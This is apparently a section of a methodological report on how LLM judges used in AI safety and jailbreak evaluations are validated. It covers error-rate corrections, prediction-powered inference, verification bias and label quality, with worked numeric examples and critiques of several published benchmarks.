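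In the rebuilt matrix, the classifier has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 84%, almost the same as judge B, so error rates like judge B's occur in practice. At a true failure rate of 2%, the classifier would report a rate of about 17.6%.

### Multiplying by precision

Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the reported attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce a harmful response) by the judge's precision. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the failures the judge missed, so even with the right precision it gives prevalence times sensitivity.

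The shortcut works well for the HarmBench classifier on Gao's own sample. The classifier flags 52.9% of responses, and multiplying by 0.835 gives 44.1%, close to the true 45.3%. The shortcut fails badly for Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge. Its precision is 0.94, but its recall is only 0.174. It flags 8.4% of the responses, and the shortcut lowers this to 7.9%, even further from the true rate. Gao acknowledges that a precision correction doesn't fix low recall.

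A more common problem is that precision changes with prevalence, so a value from one set of responses may be useless on another. This is what happens if researchers take precision from the balanced validation sets of judges A and B and apply it at a true failure rate of 2%:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged failure rate | 5.6% | 17.6% |
| Precision on the balanced validation set | 95.5% | 85.7% |
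| Shortcut with that precision | 5.3% | 15.1% |
| True precision at 2% prevalence | 30% | 10.9% |
| Shortcut with true precision | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The shortcut hardly changes either figure when it uses precision from the validation set. It comes close to the right answer for both judges when it uses the true precision at 2%, since both catch most failures. Researchers who use the shortcut should therefore estimate precision by labelling a random sample of the flagged responses from the test set.

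Schwinn and colleagues do label responses from the attacks and models that they study. They had people check 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged, and only 1,437 were found to be harmful. They left out unflagged responses because nearly all were refusals and some attacks make up to 10,000 attempts per request. This is a sensible way to count false alarms, but the sample contains none of the failures that the judge missed, so the shortcut gives at best a lower bound on the true rate. A second random sample, taken from the unflagged responses, would provide an estimate of the missed failures.

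### Do rankings need the error rates?

Many evaluations compare systems without estimating how often each one fails. A biased judge may still be good enough for this. Collot and colleagues show that if a judge has the same error rates on two systems, the measured difference between their failure rates is the true difference multiplied by J, so the order is right as long as J is positive.

This objection is correct as far as the order goes, but papers rarely report only an order. Suppose a new safety method reduces a model's failure rate from 12% to 2%:

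| | True rate | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12% | 13.6% | 25.6% |
| After | 2% | 5.6% | 17.6% |
| Difference | 10 points | 8 points | 8 points |
| Relative reduction | 83% | 59% | 31% |

Both judges show that the method works, and both shrink the difference by the same factor. But the relative reduction given in an abstract would be 59% with one judge and 31% with the other. J alone is enough to correct the difference in percentage points, but correcting the relative reduction also requires the false-positive rate.

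Dividing the difference between two judged rates by J also doesn't make it stronger evidence, because the sampling noise grows by the same factor. A difference that was within the noise before the correction is still within it afterwards.

A report also needs class-conditional error rates for each system to support the assumption that the judge's error rates are equal across systems. If these rates differ, the systems may be ranked in the wrong order, even when kappa is high. In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), significance tests using a biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 found a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, when the false positive rate should have been 5%.

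Correcting each system separately avoids the assumption but makes the estimates less precise. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this for two versions of an interactive evaluation. The interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, and the paper concludes that the correction can't support a headline result.

### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method estimates the true failure rate without using sensitivity or specificity. In prediction-powered inference, or PPI, people label a random sample of the responses from the system under test. The researchers measure how far the judge's failure rate is from the human one in that sample, and subtract the gap from the judged rate on the full test set. For yes/no verdicts, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula that amounts to:

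true failure rate = judged failure rate − (false alarms − misses) / labelled responses

Suppose people label 1,000 random responses from the model that fails 2% of the time. Judge A would typically raise 39 false alarms and miss 3 failures, so it would flag 36 too many responses, or 3.6 percentage points. Subtracting this from the 5.6% it flags gives 2%. Judge B would typically raise 157 false alarms and miss 1 failure, so it would flag 156 too many, and subtracting 15.6 points from 17.6% also gives 2%.

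A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. Chen and colleagues prove that, with the same random sample of labels, PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be for yes/no labels in large samples. Their formulas give these 95% margins for judges A and B, with 1,000 human labels and 10,000 judged responses:

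| Method | Human labels | Judge A, 2% failures | Judge B, 2% failures | Either judge, 50% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 500 of each class | ±2.2 | ±4.0 | ±2.6 |
| PPI | Random sample | ±1.3 | ±2.4 | ±2.2 |
| PPI++ | Random sample | ±0.8 | ±0.8 | ±2.0 |
| Human labels only | Random sample | ±0.9 | ±0.9 | ±3.1 |

PPI++ performs best in every column, but at 2% it barely improves on using the human labels alone, and plain PPI is worse than using only those labels. The judge is much more useful at 50%.

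Arawjo expresses the benefit as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge. This depends on the squared correlation between human and judge labels. At a true failure rate of 50%, the squared correlation is 0.65 for both judges, and the 1,000 human labels have an effective sample size of about 2,440. At 2%, the squared correlation falls to 0.24 for judge A and 0.09 for judge B, and the effective sample sizes are about 1,275 and 1,085. Arawjo advises aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. Judge B would therefore exceed the 0.4 target on a balanced validation set but add little precision on a task with a 2% failure rate.

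PPI++ also works better with weak judges. In Fiedler's law example, the true failure rate was 66.6%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gave 98.1%, while PPI++ used the same labels to estimate 63.0%, with an interval from 57.9% to 67.8% that contains the true rate. As J approaches zero, PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts less weight, and its estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone.

Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast on real votes from Chatbot Arena. They used two judges to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, with human labels for 10% of the comparisons, or only about 41 to 49 labels for each pair of models. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. The human labels alone would have given intervals of roughly 25 points. Both judges were poor, and although PPI++ kept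 them from widening the intervals much, they added little to the human labels.

The drawback of PPI is that it needs labels from the system under test, in the proportions in which its failures occur. Lee and colleagues show that PPI is biased when prevalence differs between the labelled sample and the test set, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Judge A's balanced validation set has 20 false alarms and 80 misses, so PPI would add 6 points to 5.6% and give 11.6% instead of the correct 2%. For Judge B, it would subtract 6 points from 17.6% and also give 11.6%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 2% in both cases.

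PPI++ needs new labels for every system. Reusing labels from another system biases its estimate, and Fiedler proves that the only weight that removes this bias is 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen estimator. The choice between the two methods therefore depends mostly on whether researchers have labels for the system they are evaluating. If they only have labels from another system, they can use Rogan-Gladen, provided the judge's error rates are the same for both systems.

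PPI weakens the argument that every evaluation must report sensitivity and specificity, but not the argument for publishing the confusion matrix. PPI's correction uses the difference between false alarms and misses, its margin of error also uses their sum, and PPI++ needs all four cells to choose its weight. For readers to apply PPI, a report must release these four counts for a random sample of each system's responses, along with the number of test responses and the number the judge flagged.

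The counts aren't quite enough to compare systems that answered the same prompts, because they don't show whether the systems failed on the same ones. For that, readers need a file that lists the prompt, the system, the judge's verdict and any human label for each response. The file can leave out the responses themselves, so evaluators can release it even when the responses are too dangerous to publish.

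## Which responses are labelled, and by whom

The counts in a confusion matrix depend on how researchers chose the responses for people to label. A random sample of the test set is the simplest choice, but it contains few failures when failures are rare. Many researchers therefore choose responses by the judge's verdict, or collect known failures and known non-failures separately. This choice determines which figures readers can take straight from the counts:

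| How researchers chose the responses | Raw counts are a fair guide to | Raw counts mislead about |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the test set | Every figure | None |
| By verdict, such as 100 flagged and 100 passed | Precision; share of failures among passed responses | Sensitivity, specificity, agreement, kappa |
| By true class, such as 100 failures and 100 non-failures | Sensitivity and specificity | Precision, prevalence, agreement, kappa |
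| Flagged responses only | Precision | Every other figure |

Collecting the true classes separately can also make a judge's sensitivity look too high. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that medical studies with this design tend to include patients whose condition is unusually clear-cut. The equivalent in a judge's validation set would be too many blatant cases.

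### Sampling by the judge's verdict

Doctors often perform a definitive test only on patients whose screening test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test exceeds a threshold, so researchers know little about cancer in men below it. If they calculate the blood test's sensitivity from the men who had a biopsy, the result is too high. This error is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

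The same thing happens when researchers use a judge's verdicts to choose which responses to label. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 test responses and passes 9,000, and people label 200 from each group. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, Begg and Greenes apply the proportions found among the checked cases to the unchecked ones. Each flagged response in the sample then stands for 5 responses, and each passed one for 45:

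| | Labelled sample | Weight | Estimate for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, failure | 120 | 5 | 600 |
| Flagged, non-failure | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Passed, failure | 4 | 45 | 180 |
| Passed, non-failure | 196 | 45 | 8,820 |
| Sensitivity | 97% | | 77% |
| Specificity | 71% | | 96% |
| Agreement rate | 79% | | 94% |
| Precision | 60% | | 60% |

The raw counts make the judge look excellent at finding failures and poor at passing good responses. Putting the raw error rates into the Rogan-Gladen correction would give a failure rate of −28%. The weighted counts directly give a failure rate of 780 out of 10,000, or 7.8%. To calculate this, readers need the numbers of responses the judge flagged and passed in both the whole test set and the sample.

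Precision is the same in both columns. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* confirms that precision stays unbiased as long as selection depends only on the test result. If researchers chose to label the flagged responses that looked most interesting, precision would be biased too, and the weights couldn't correct the bias.

Sampling by verdict can also capture more failures than random sampling yet estimate sensitivity less precisely. The sample above contains 124 failures, while a random sample of 400 responses would contain about 31. But the margin of error for sensitivity is about ±17 points for the sample above and ±15 for the random one, because the first estimate depends mostly on four missed failures that count 45 times each. The simulation study named above found that corrections for verification bias are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

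The 88% sensitivity calculated earlier for the judge in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* also depends on the sampling, because it comes from equal numbers of flagged and passed responses. If the judge flagged only 10% of a test set, and the error rate within each group were the same as in the sample, its sensitivity on that test set would be 46%.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, compare their own method, SAR, with an earlier one, Introspection Adapters. Both aim to get a fine-tuned model to describe a hidden behaviour it learned in training. An LLM judge decides whether each response describes the behaviour. To check the judge, they sampled up to seven responses for each combination of behaviour, method and verdict, and weighted the raters' votes by how often the judge gave each verdict.

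The weighting reversed the order of the two methods for one of the seven behaviours. For that behaviour, the judge had found a correct description in 3% of SAR's responses and 9% of the earlier method's, but the corrected rates were 40% and 15%. Since the judge had rejected 97% of SAR's responses, the 40% depends almost entirely on the labels of about seven rejected responses. Changing one of those labels would move the rate by about 14 points.

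### Labels on flagged responses only

A judge called StrongREJECT had flagged all 6,642 labelled responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, by scoring their harmfulness above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper describes 1,437 of these as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%). The percentages are evidently swapped, since the counts give 22% and 78%, and the paper also reports that responses become rarer as the human harmfulness rating rises. By the counts, nearly four in five of the judge's flags were wrong, whereas the printed percentages would mean that most were right.

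This design can estimate StrongREJECT's precision, which was 22% on this mix of models and requests, but not its sensitivity or specificity. Calculated from the raw counts, sensitivity would be 100% and specificity 0%, whatever the judge's true error rates are.

The researchers also used the labels to test four other judges on 2,746 responses, half of them harmful. These judges did little better than chance. Balancing the classes removes the effect of prevalence, but selection still affects the result because all the harmless responses had already misled one judge, and the study finds that judges tend to fail on the same responses.

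Suppose, for example, that StrongREJECT flags 500 of 10,000 responses, of which 110 are harmful, and correctly passes the other 9,500. A second judge flags half of the harmful responses and half of the harmless ones among those 500, and passes everything else. On the 500 flagged responses, the only ones labelled, the second judge does no better than chance, with a Youden's J of zero. On the full set, it wrongly flags 195 of 9,890 harmless responses, or 2%, and its J is 0.48. The study is therefore good evidence that these judges perform poorly on the responses that StrongREJECT flags, but not that they are close to chance on all of a model's responses.

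The random sample of passed responses suggested earlier may not be enough when nearly all of them are refusals. If people labelled 300 of 100,000 passed responses and found no failures, the rest could still contain about 1,000. A better plan is to sample more heavily from scores just below the cut-off, where missed failures are probably most common, and weight the labels to correct for the uneven sampling.

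### Reviewing only the disagreements

Researchers often recheck the responses on which the judge and the annotators disagree, and correct any labels the annotators got wrong. This can raise the agreement rate but never lower it, because a disagreement becomes an agreement if the reviewer sides with the judge and remains a disagreement if the reviewer sides with the annotators. The review also misses mistakes that the judge and the annotators both made, since it covers only the responses on which they disagree.

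In diagnostic testing this is called discrepant or discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against it because it produces biased estimates. In this invented example, an expert reviews either the 60 disagreements or all 1,000 responses:

| | First labels | After reviewing disagreements | After reviewing everything |
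|---|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 80 | 95 | 91 |
| Failures missed | 40 | 15 | 35 |
| Non-failures flagged | 20 | 5 | 9 |
| Non-failures passed | 860 | 885 | 865 |
| Agreement rate | 94% | 98% | 95.6% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 86% | 72% |

The first labels understated the judge's performance, but the partial review overstates it. Of the 860 responses that the judge and the annotator had both called non-failures, 20 were failures, and the partial review misses all of them. If the expert is always right, the partial review overstates the agreement rate by exactly the share of responses on which the judge and the annotator made the same mistake, which is 2.4% here. Shared mistakes are more likely when annotators can see the judge's verdict while labelling.

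Two evaluations of medical tests handled conflicting results differently. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, researchers investigated 62 conflicting results and then recalculated the test's agreement with the reference on positive cases, which rose to 95.3%. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, researchers published their investigation of conflicting results but did not change the original performance figures. The second approach suits LLM judges too. Researchers who want better labels can also send the expert a random sample of the agreements, mixed in with the disagreements, and weight the results.

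### The same judge on different models

A confusion matrix also belongs to the model whose responses people labelled. Fiedler shows how much can change from one model to another, again using Mistral Large to judge reasoning on MMLU-Pro. These are the results for biology questions, with a wrong answer as the positive class:

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 35% | 40% |
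| Specificity | 75% | 99% |
| Youden's J | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The 95% interval for the difference in J runs from 0.13 to 0.46, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Most of it comes from false alarms. The judge flagged 25% of Gemma's right answers and only 1% of Qwen's.

A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also wrongly flagged 25% of Gemma 3's right answers, which suggests that the cause lies in the responses. The judges saw each response's reasoning but not its final answer, so they would have had nothing to approve if Gemma 3 often gave a right answer with little reasoning. In that case, the judge and the reference label were measuring slightly different things, and this affected one model far more than the other.

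Fiedler then compared the two models with several methods. Gemma's true failure rate was 4.8 points lower than Qwen's, but most of the methods missed this:

| Method | Gemma's failure rate minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | −4.8 points | |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | +12.7 | +7.9 to +17.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both | +33.0 | +19.4 to +49.3 |
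| Rogan-Gladen, with each model's own error rates | +0.2 | −52.8 to +63.5 |
| PPI++, with each model's own labels | −14.9 | −23.7 to −5.9 |

The difference estimated from the uncorrected verdicts already had the wrong sign. Applying Qwen's error rates to both models more than doubled it, because the correction divides the difference by Qwen's J of 0.38. Using separate error rates removed the confident mistake but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the right sign but overestimated the difference.

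This is compatible with the finding by Lee and colleagues that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the validation set and the test set have different failure rates, because their simulated judge had the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets. They varied the share of correct answers in the validation set from 25% to 75%, with the test set fixed at 50%, and this was the only one of the five estimators they compared that stayed unbiased. The correction doesn't account for a change in how easily the judge recognises a failure or a non-failure, as happened between Gemma and Qwen.

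Lee and colleagues state this assumption and suggest relaxing it by estimating separate confusion matrices for groups such as short and long responses. This works only if the groups capture whatever makes one model's responses harder to judge.

When the assumption fails, the error in the corrected failure rate is:

error = [failure rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − failure rate) × change in specificity] / J

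The changes are measured from the labelled model to the new one, and J is the judge's value on the labelled model. Specificity again matters most when failures are rare. If judge A wrongly flagged 6% of a new model's good responses, instead of the 4% it flagged on the labelled model, the corrected failure rate would be about 4.5% when the true rate was 2%.

Researchers would need roughly 1,900 labelled non-failures from each model to have an 80% chance of telling a false-positive rate of 4% from one of 6%. A validation with a few hundred labels can therefore find no significant difference between a judge's error rates on two models even when the difference is large enough to ruin a comparison of them. On Fiedler's maths questions, for example, the interval for the difference in J between Gemma and Qwen included zero. The two models were practically tied, but using the same error rates for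 both made Gemma look 8.9 points worse, with an interval that excluded zero.

### Who the labellers are

The reference labels also depend on the people who provide them. Kutsyk and Zieliński compared their judge with three unpaid volunteers, the paper's first author and two other language models. None of the raters could see the judge's verdicts or which method had produced a response. The judge's kappa varied widely:

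| Reference | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Majority of the volunteers | 0.31 |
| First author | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.41 |
| Majority of all raters | 0.53 |

A paper could truthfully report the judge's agreement with people as 0.31 or 0.61, depending on whether it used the volunteers' labels or the author's. The two figures may differ because the volunteers misunderstood a difficult task, or because the author shares assumptions with the judge's prompt that other readers wouldn't. The author and the two models agreed with one another at kappas of 0.64 to 0.66, more closely than any of them agreed with the judge. Kutsyk and Zieliński conclude that the judge makes systematic errors, though the models could also be making some of the same mistakes as the author.

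Agreement among annotators helps readers interpret a result like this, but high agreement doesn't guarantee good labels. If three annotators each mislabel 10% of responses independently, their majority label is wrong on only 2.8%. But if the same confusing responses mislead all three, the majority label is wrong on close to 10%, even though the annotators agree with one another.

Label errors distort a judge's measured sensitivity most when failures are rare. Suppose a perfect judge grades 1,000 responses, of which 20 are failures, and annotators mislabel 2% of each class. They will label about 20 good responses as failures, along with nearly all of the 20 real ones. The judge correctly passes those good responses, so its measured sensitivity is about 50%. To prevent this, a second person can check every response that an annotator labelled a failure. Checking them all, whatever the judge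 decided, avoids the bias of reviewing only those where the judge and annotator disagree.

Checks on the labellers often use small samples. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, most of the labels came from a commercial labelling service, which labelled 4,272 responses and whose workers first had to pass a ten-example quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 of the labels and agreed with 95% of them, which is consistent with a true agreement rate of about 88% to 98%.

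A judge's measured accuracy also depends on how failure is defined. The labellers in that study rated responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted level 3 (partial compliance, with caveats or incomplete instructions) as harmful, along with compliant responses whose instructions wouldn't work. A judge with a stricter definition would seem to miss failures even if it applied its own definition perfectly. When the reference standard is imperfect, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends the terms "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. These terms make it clear that the figures measure agreement with particular people.

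### Responses with no single right label

Annotators can disagree without making mistakes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why people give different ratings. They may make mistakes, have different but reasonable interpretations, or consider more than one answer reasonable and have to pick one.

The last reason can change a majority label without anyone changing their opinion. Suppose 30% of people think that only "unsafe" is a reasonable label for a response, 30% think that only "safe" is, and 40% would accept either. If the 40% all pick the same label when they have to choose, that label will have a 70% majority. A judge that is also undecided but picks the other label will be marked wrong, even though 70% of people would accept its answer.

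Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every label they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option for cases where both labels are reasonable. Evaluators then have to decide how many raters must consider "unsafe" reasonable before a response counts as a failure. This is a policy decision, and it affects the headline failure rate.

They tested their method on five commercial language models, which judged toxicity in Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments. The judge selected by standard validation performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by their method. They measured performance by how well a judge reproduces people's decisions about which content to filter and people's estimates of how common toxicity is. This evidence comes from one task on which people are known to disagree, so the loss may be much smaller on tasks such as judging maths answers.

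Evaluations commonly drop the responses on which annotators disagreed, but this removes many of the hardest cases. Reporting a range for the judge's agreement rate is more informative. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) proposes a performance interval that allows for items with several correct responses. As a simple version, suppose 160 of 200 responses have a clear label and a judge gets 150 of them right. Its agreement rate across all 200 is 75% if its verdicts on the other 40 all count as wrong, and 95% if they all count as right.

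### How many labels are enough

Only the labelled failures help to measure a judge's sensitivity. This table assumes that people label a random sample from a test set in which 2% of responses are failures:

| Labelled failures | Total labels needed | 95% margin if sensitivity is 90% | Highest plausible miss rate if the judge missed none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | ±19 points | 26% |
| 30 | 1,500 | ±11 points | 10% |
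| 100 | 5,000 | ±6 points | 3% |
| 300 | 15,000 | ±3 points | 1% |

The last column is a one-sided 95% limit. For 30 or more labelled failures, it is approximately three divided by the number of failures. A judge that caught all ten failures in its validation set might therefore still miss a quarter of the failures in the test set. The same limits apply to the false-positive rate, with non-failures in place of failures.

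These figures assume that the labelled responses are independent, but evaluators often collect several responses to each prompt. Suppose people label 200 responses, five to each of 40 prompts, and the judge's errors on responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The labels then provide about as much information as 67 independent ones. Several votes on one response aren't independent either. In Kutsyk and Zieliński's results, 48 votes on one behaviour come from about 14 responses. Researchers can account for responses sharing a prompt by resampling whole prompts when they calculate intervals. When they compare models, they should also keep the models' responses to the same prompt together, as Fiedler does.

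Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticises the usual practice of comparing a judge with experts on a convenience sample, without justifying its size, and then discarding the experts' ratings once agreement passes a threshold. Kim proposes planning the number of human reviews in advance and combining the judge's ratings of every response with human ratings of a random subset. In the simplest case, the final estimate is the same as the one from prediction-powered inference.

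The plan starts with the number of human ratings that would be enough without a judge, n*. The researchers also need R², the squared correlation between human and judge ratings, which they can estimate from a pilot study. If the judge rates N responses and people rate a share π of them, the design has the required precision when:

N / n* = 1 + (1 − π)(1 − R²) / π

With a target (n*) of 200 ratings, an R² of 0.7 and 2,000 judged responses, people need to rate only 65. Judging more responses reduces that number by less and less, because it cannot fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

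The saving depends on a good estimate of R². If R² were 0.4 instead of 0.7, the 65 ratings would be equivalent to about 106 instead of 200. At a true failure rate of 2%, given the squared correlations reported earlier, matching 1,000 human labels would still take at least 760 labels with judge A and 910 with judge B.

Kim's method is designed to estimate the average rating or failure rate precisely, not the judge's sensitivity. If 2% of responses are failures, a random sample of 65 would contain only one or two, too few to estimate the share of failures the judge misses. Researchers who want to publish the judge's error rates on both failing and passing responses need a separate target for each class.

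Kim also shows how to divide human reviews between responses on which the judge is more reliable and those on which it is less reliable. With 500 judged responses in each group and R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, the smallest human sample that matches the precision of 200 human ratings has 33 responses from the first group and 61 from the second. The gain over a uniform sample is modest, at most 12.9% in Kim's examples.

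### Validating the label behind the metric

A judge's verdict often passes through several steps before it becomes part of a headline figure. Kutsyk and Zieliński argue that checking each decision separately isn't enough, because most decisions could be right and still be combined wrongly. So they asked raters to check the final label on each response.

One metric is the share of responses in which a model claims a specific behaviour that it doesn't have. One judge decides whether a response describes the true behaviour, and a second process classifies the responses that don't. By the judges' labels, these false claims make up 59% of responses with the earlier method and 29% with SAR. The abstract's wording is that SAR "roughly halves" the rate. After correction with all the raters' votes, the rates are 59% and 35%, a reduction of 41%. With only the volunteers' votes, they are 51% and 40%,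 a reduction of 22%. Both corrections are incomplete because they take the first judge's decisions as given.

Their main metric counts a prompt as a success if at least one of five responses describes the true behaviour, but the raters assessed single responses and didn't check this step. If a judge accepts 5% of wrong responses and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of five wrong responses 23% of the time.

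False positives inflate the failure rate more as the number of attempts per request grows. Suppose a safety evaluation counts a request as a failure if the judge flags any of 100 responses to it. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, 63% of requests with no harmful response would count as failures. The metric would be nearly useless, even though the judge's specificity of 99% would look excellent in a validation statement. To validate such a metric, people need to label every response to a random sample of requests, so that researchers can compare the human and judge verdicts on each request.

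## Validation in safety evaluation reports

Published safety evaluations differ widely in how much they disclose about their judges. Meguimtsop and colleagues report agreement and kappa for SciIntBench, the research misconduct benchmark described earlier. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports the judge's error rate on each true class. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports its judge's error rate on each true class and the counts behind those rates. The last two evaluations measure resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give harmful help that it would normally refuse.

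| | Meguimtsop and colleagues | Maple and colleagues | Timm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled responses | 997 | 859 | 600 |
| Agreement rate | 90.8% | Not given | 89.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.857 | Not given | 0.77, from the counts |
| False-negative rate | Not given | 16.4% | 23.6% |
| False-positive rate | Not given | 37.9% | 2.3% |

### Agreement and kappa in SciIntBench

The human audit of SciIntBench covered 200 responses for each of the five wordings, although three responses turned out to be failed generations. An appendix breaks down the agreement between GPT-5.5, the main judge, and the majority of the three annotators:

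| Wording | Judged rate of helping with misconduct | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 20.6% | 87.5% | 0.616 | 25 of 200 |
| Overt | 44.5% | 93.0% | 0.858 | 14 of 200 |
| Covert | 54.6% | 77.7% | 0.545 | 44 of 197 |
| Most covert | 71.7% | 96.5% | 0.910 | 7 of 200 |
| Benign | | 99.0% | 0.870 | 2 of 200 |

The headline figure of 71.7% comes from the most covert wording, where the judge and the annotators disagreed on only seven responses. Even if the judge erred in the same direction on all seven, the judged rate in the audited sample would be off by 3.5 points. The pooled agreement rate therefore understates how well the 71.7% figure is supported.

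For the covert wording, however, the judged rate would be off by 22 percentage points if all 44 disagreements went the same way. The paper doesn't report how many went each way, so readers can't tell whether the 10-point rise from overt to covert wording is real or comes from the judge's errors. The annotators also found these responses hard and were unanimous on only 77.2% of them.

The pooled kappa of 0.857 also overstates the judge's agreement with the annotators. It implies chance agreement of about 36%, given an agreement rate of 90.8%. With two labels, chance agreement can't be far below 50% for raters who agree this often. The researchers probably calculated kappa over four labels, because responses to benign requests have their own pair, "helpful compliance" and "false refusal". The judge gets a different prompt for benign requests, so it never has to choose between the pairs, but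 using the right pair still raises kappa. On the four misconduct wordings alone, the judge agreed with the annotators on 707 of 797 responses, or 88.7%. If about half of those responses were refusals, as in the whole benchmark, kappa is about 0.77.

### Error rates without counts in the MLCommons benchmark

The industry consortium MLCommons measures how much more often a model responds unsafely to a harmful request when it is written as a jailbreak than when it is stated plainly. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 264 requests covering 11 hazards. Several LLM judges first check whether the model refused. If it didn't, they score whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives usable help. For most hazards, a top score on either makes the response unsafe. By this measure, 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks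 were unsafe. MLCommons calls this difference of 7.57 points the Resilience Gap.

Maple and colleagues validated the judges against 859 responses labelled by people. Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses, with an inter-rater reliability of 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two underlying scores. Each of the remaining responses had one reviewer. The judges passed 16.4% of the responses labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those labelled safe. The team had tuned the judges to miss few unsafe responses and accepted more false alarms as a result.

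If these rates held on the test set, the judge would label about 42% of responses unsafe for a model with a true unsafe rate of 10%, and 37.9% for a model that gave no unsafe responses.

But the same rates can't have held on the test set, because both of the benchmark's overall results are far below the 37.9% false-positive rate. With those rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction would turn the 18.65% result for jailbreaks into −42%, which is impossible. If the judges flag unsafe responses more often than safe ones, their false-positive rate on the test set was at most about 19% for jailbreaks and 11% for plain requests.

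A different mix of responses could explain this. Plain refusals are easy to recognise, so a test set with many of them will produce few false alarms. The labelled responses also came from only 15 requests and 10 jailbreak techniques and didn't cover two techniques that the benchmark added later. The researchers used the same labels to choose between candidate judges, but this should have made the chosen judge's error rates look too low, not too high.

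Readers can't use the published rates to correct the results. If the judges detected 83.6% of unsafe responses on the test set, as they did in validation, the true unsafe rate under attack could be anywhere from 0% to 22%. Readers also can't calculate a margin of error for the two error rates, because the paper doesn't report how many of the 859 responses were unsafe.

Maple and colleagues acknowledge much of this, writing that the unsafe rates "should not be treated as precise point estimates". The validation of their judges also affected what they published, which is rare in such reports. They withheld each model's results on individual hazards because they had decided to publish such sensitive results only with margins of error, and couldn't yet include the judges' errors in those margins.

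### When a comparison cancels the judge's errors

Despite these error rates, Maple and colleagues consider the judges stable enough for relative grading. They divide each model's judged unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference model, which is meant to cancel out errors the judges make on both models. A ratio of up to 0.5 is graded "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 to below 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". A separate grade, "Excellent", requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%.

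The argument works for misses but not for false alarms. Equally common false alarms add the same number of points to both judged rates. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels them. Dividing one by the other does not, as with the relative reductions discussed earlier, and the false alarms pull the ratio towards 1.

Suppose the reference model's true unsafe rate is 5%. These are the grades that other models would receive, first with the published error rates and then with a false-positive rate of 10%, which is closer to what the benchmark's results allow:

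| True unsafe rate | Correct ratio and grade | With 37.9% false positives | With 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4, Very Good | 0.97, Good | 0.84, Good |
| 10% | 2.0, Fair | 1.06, Good | 1.27, Good |
| 20% | 4.0, Poor | 1.17, Good | 1.81, Fair |

With the published rates, no model could be graded "Poor", because the highest possible ratio is 83.6% divided by 37.9%, or 2.2. The order of the models would still be right, but the grades would hide most of the differences between them.

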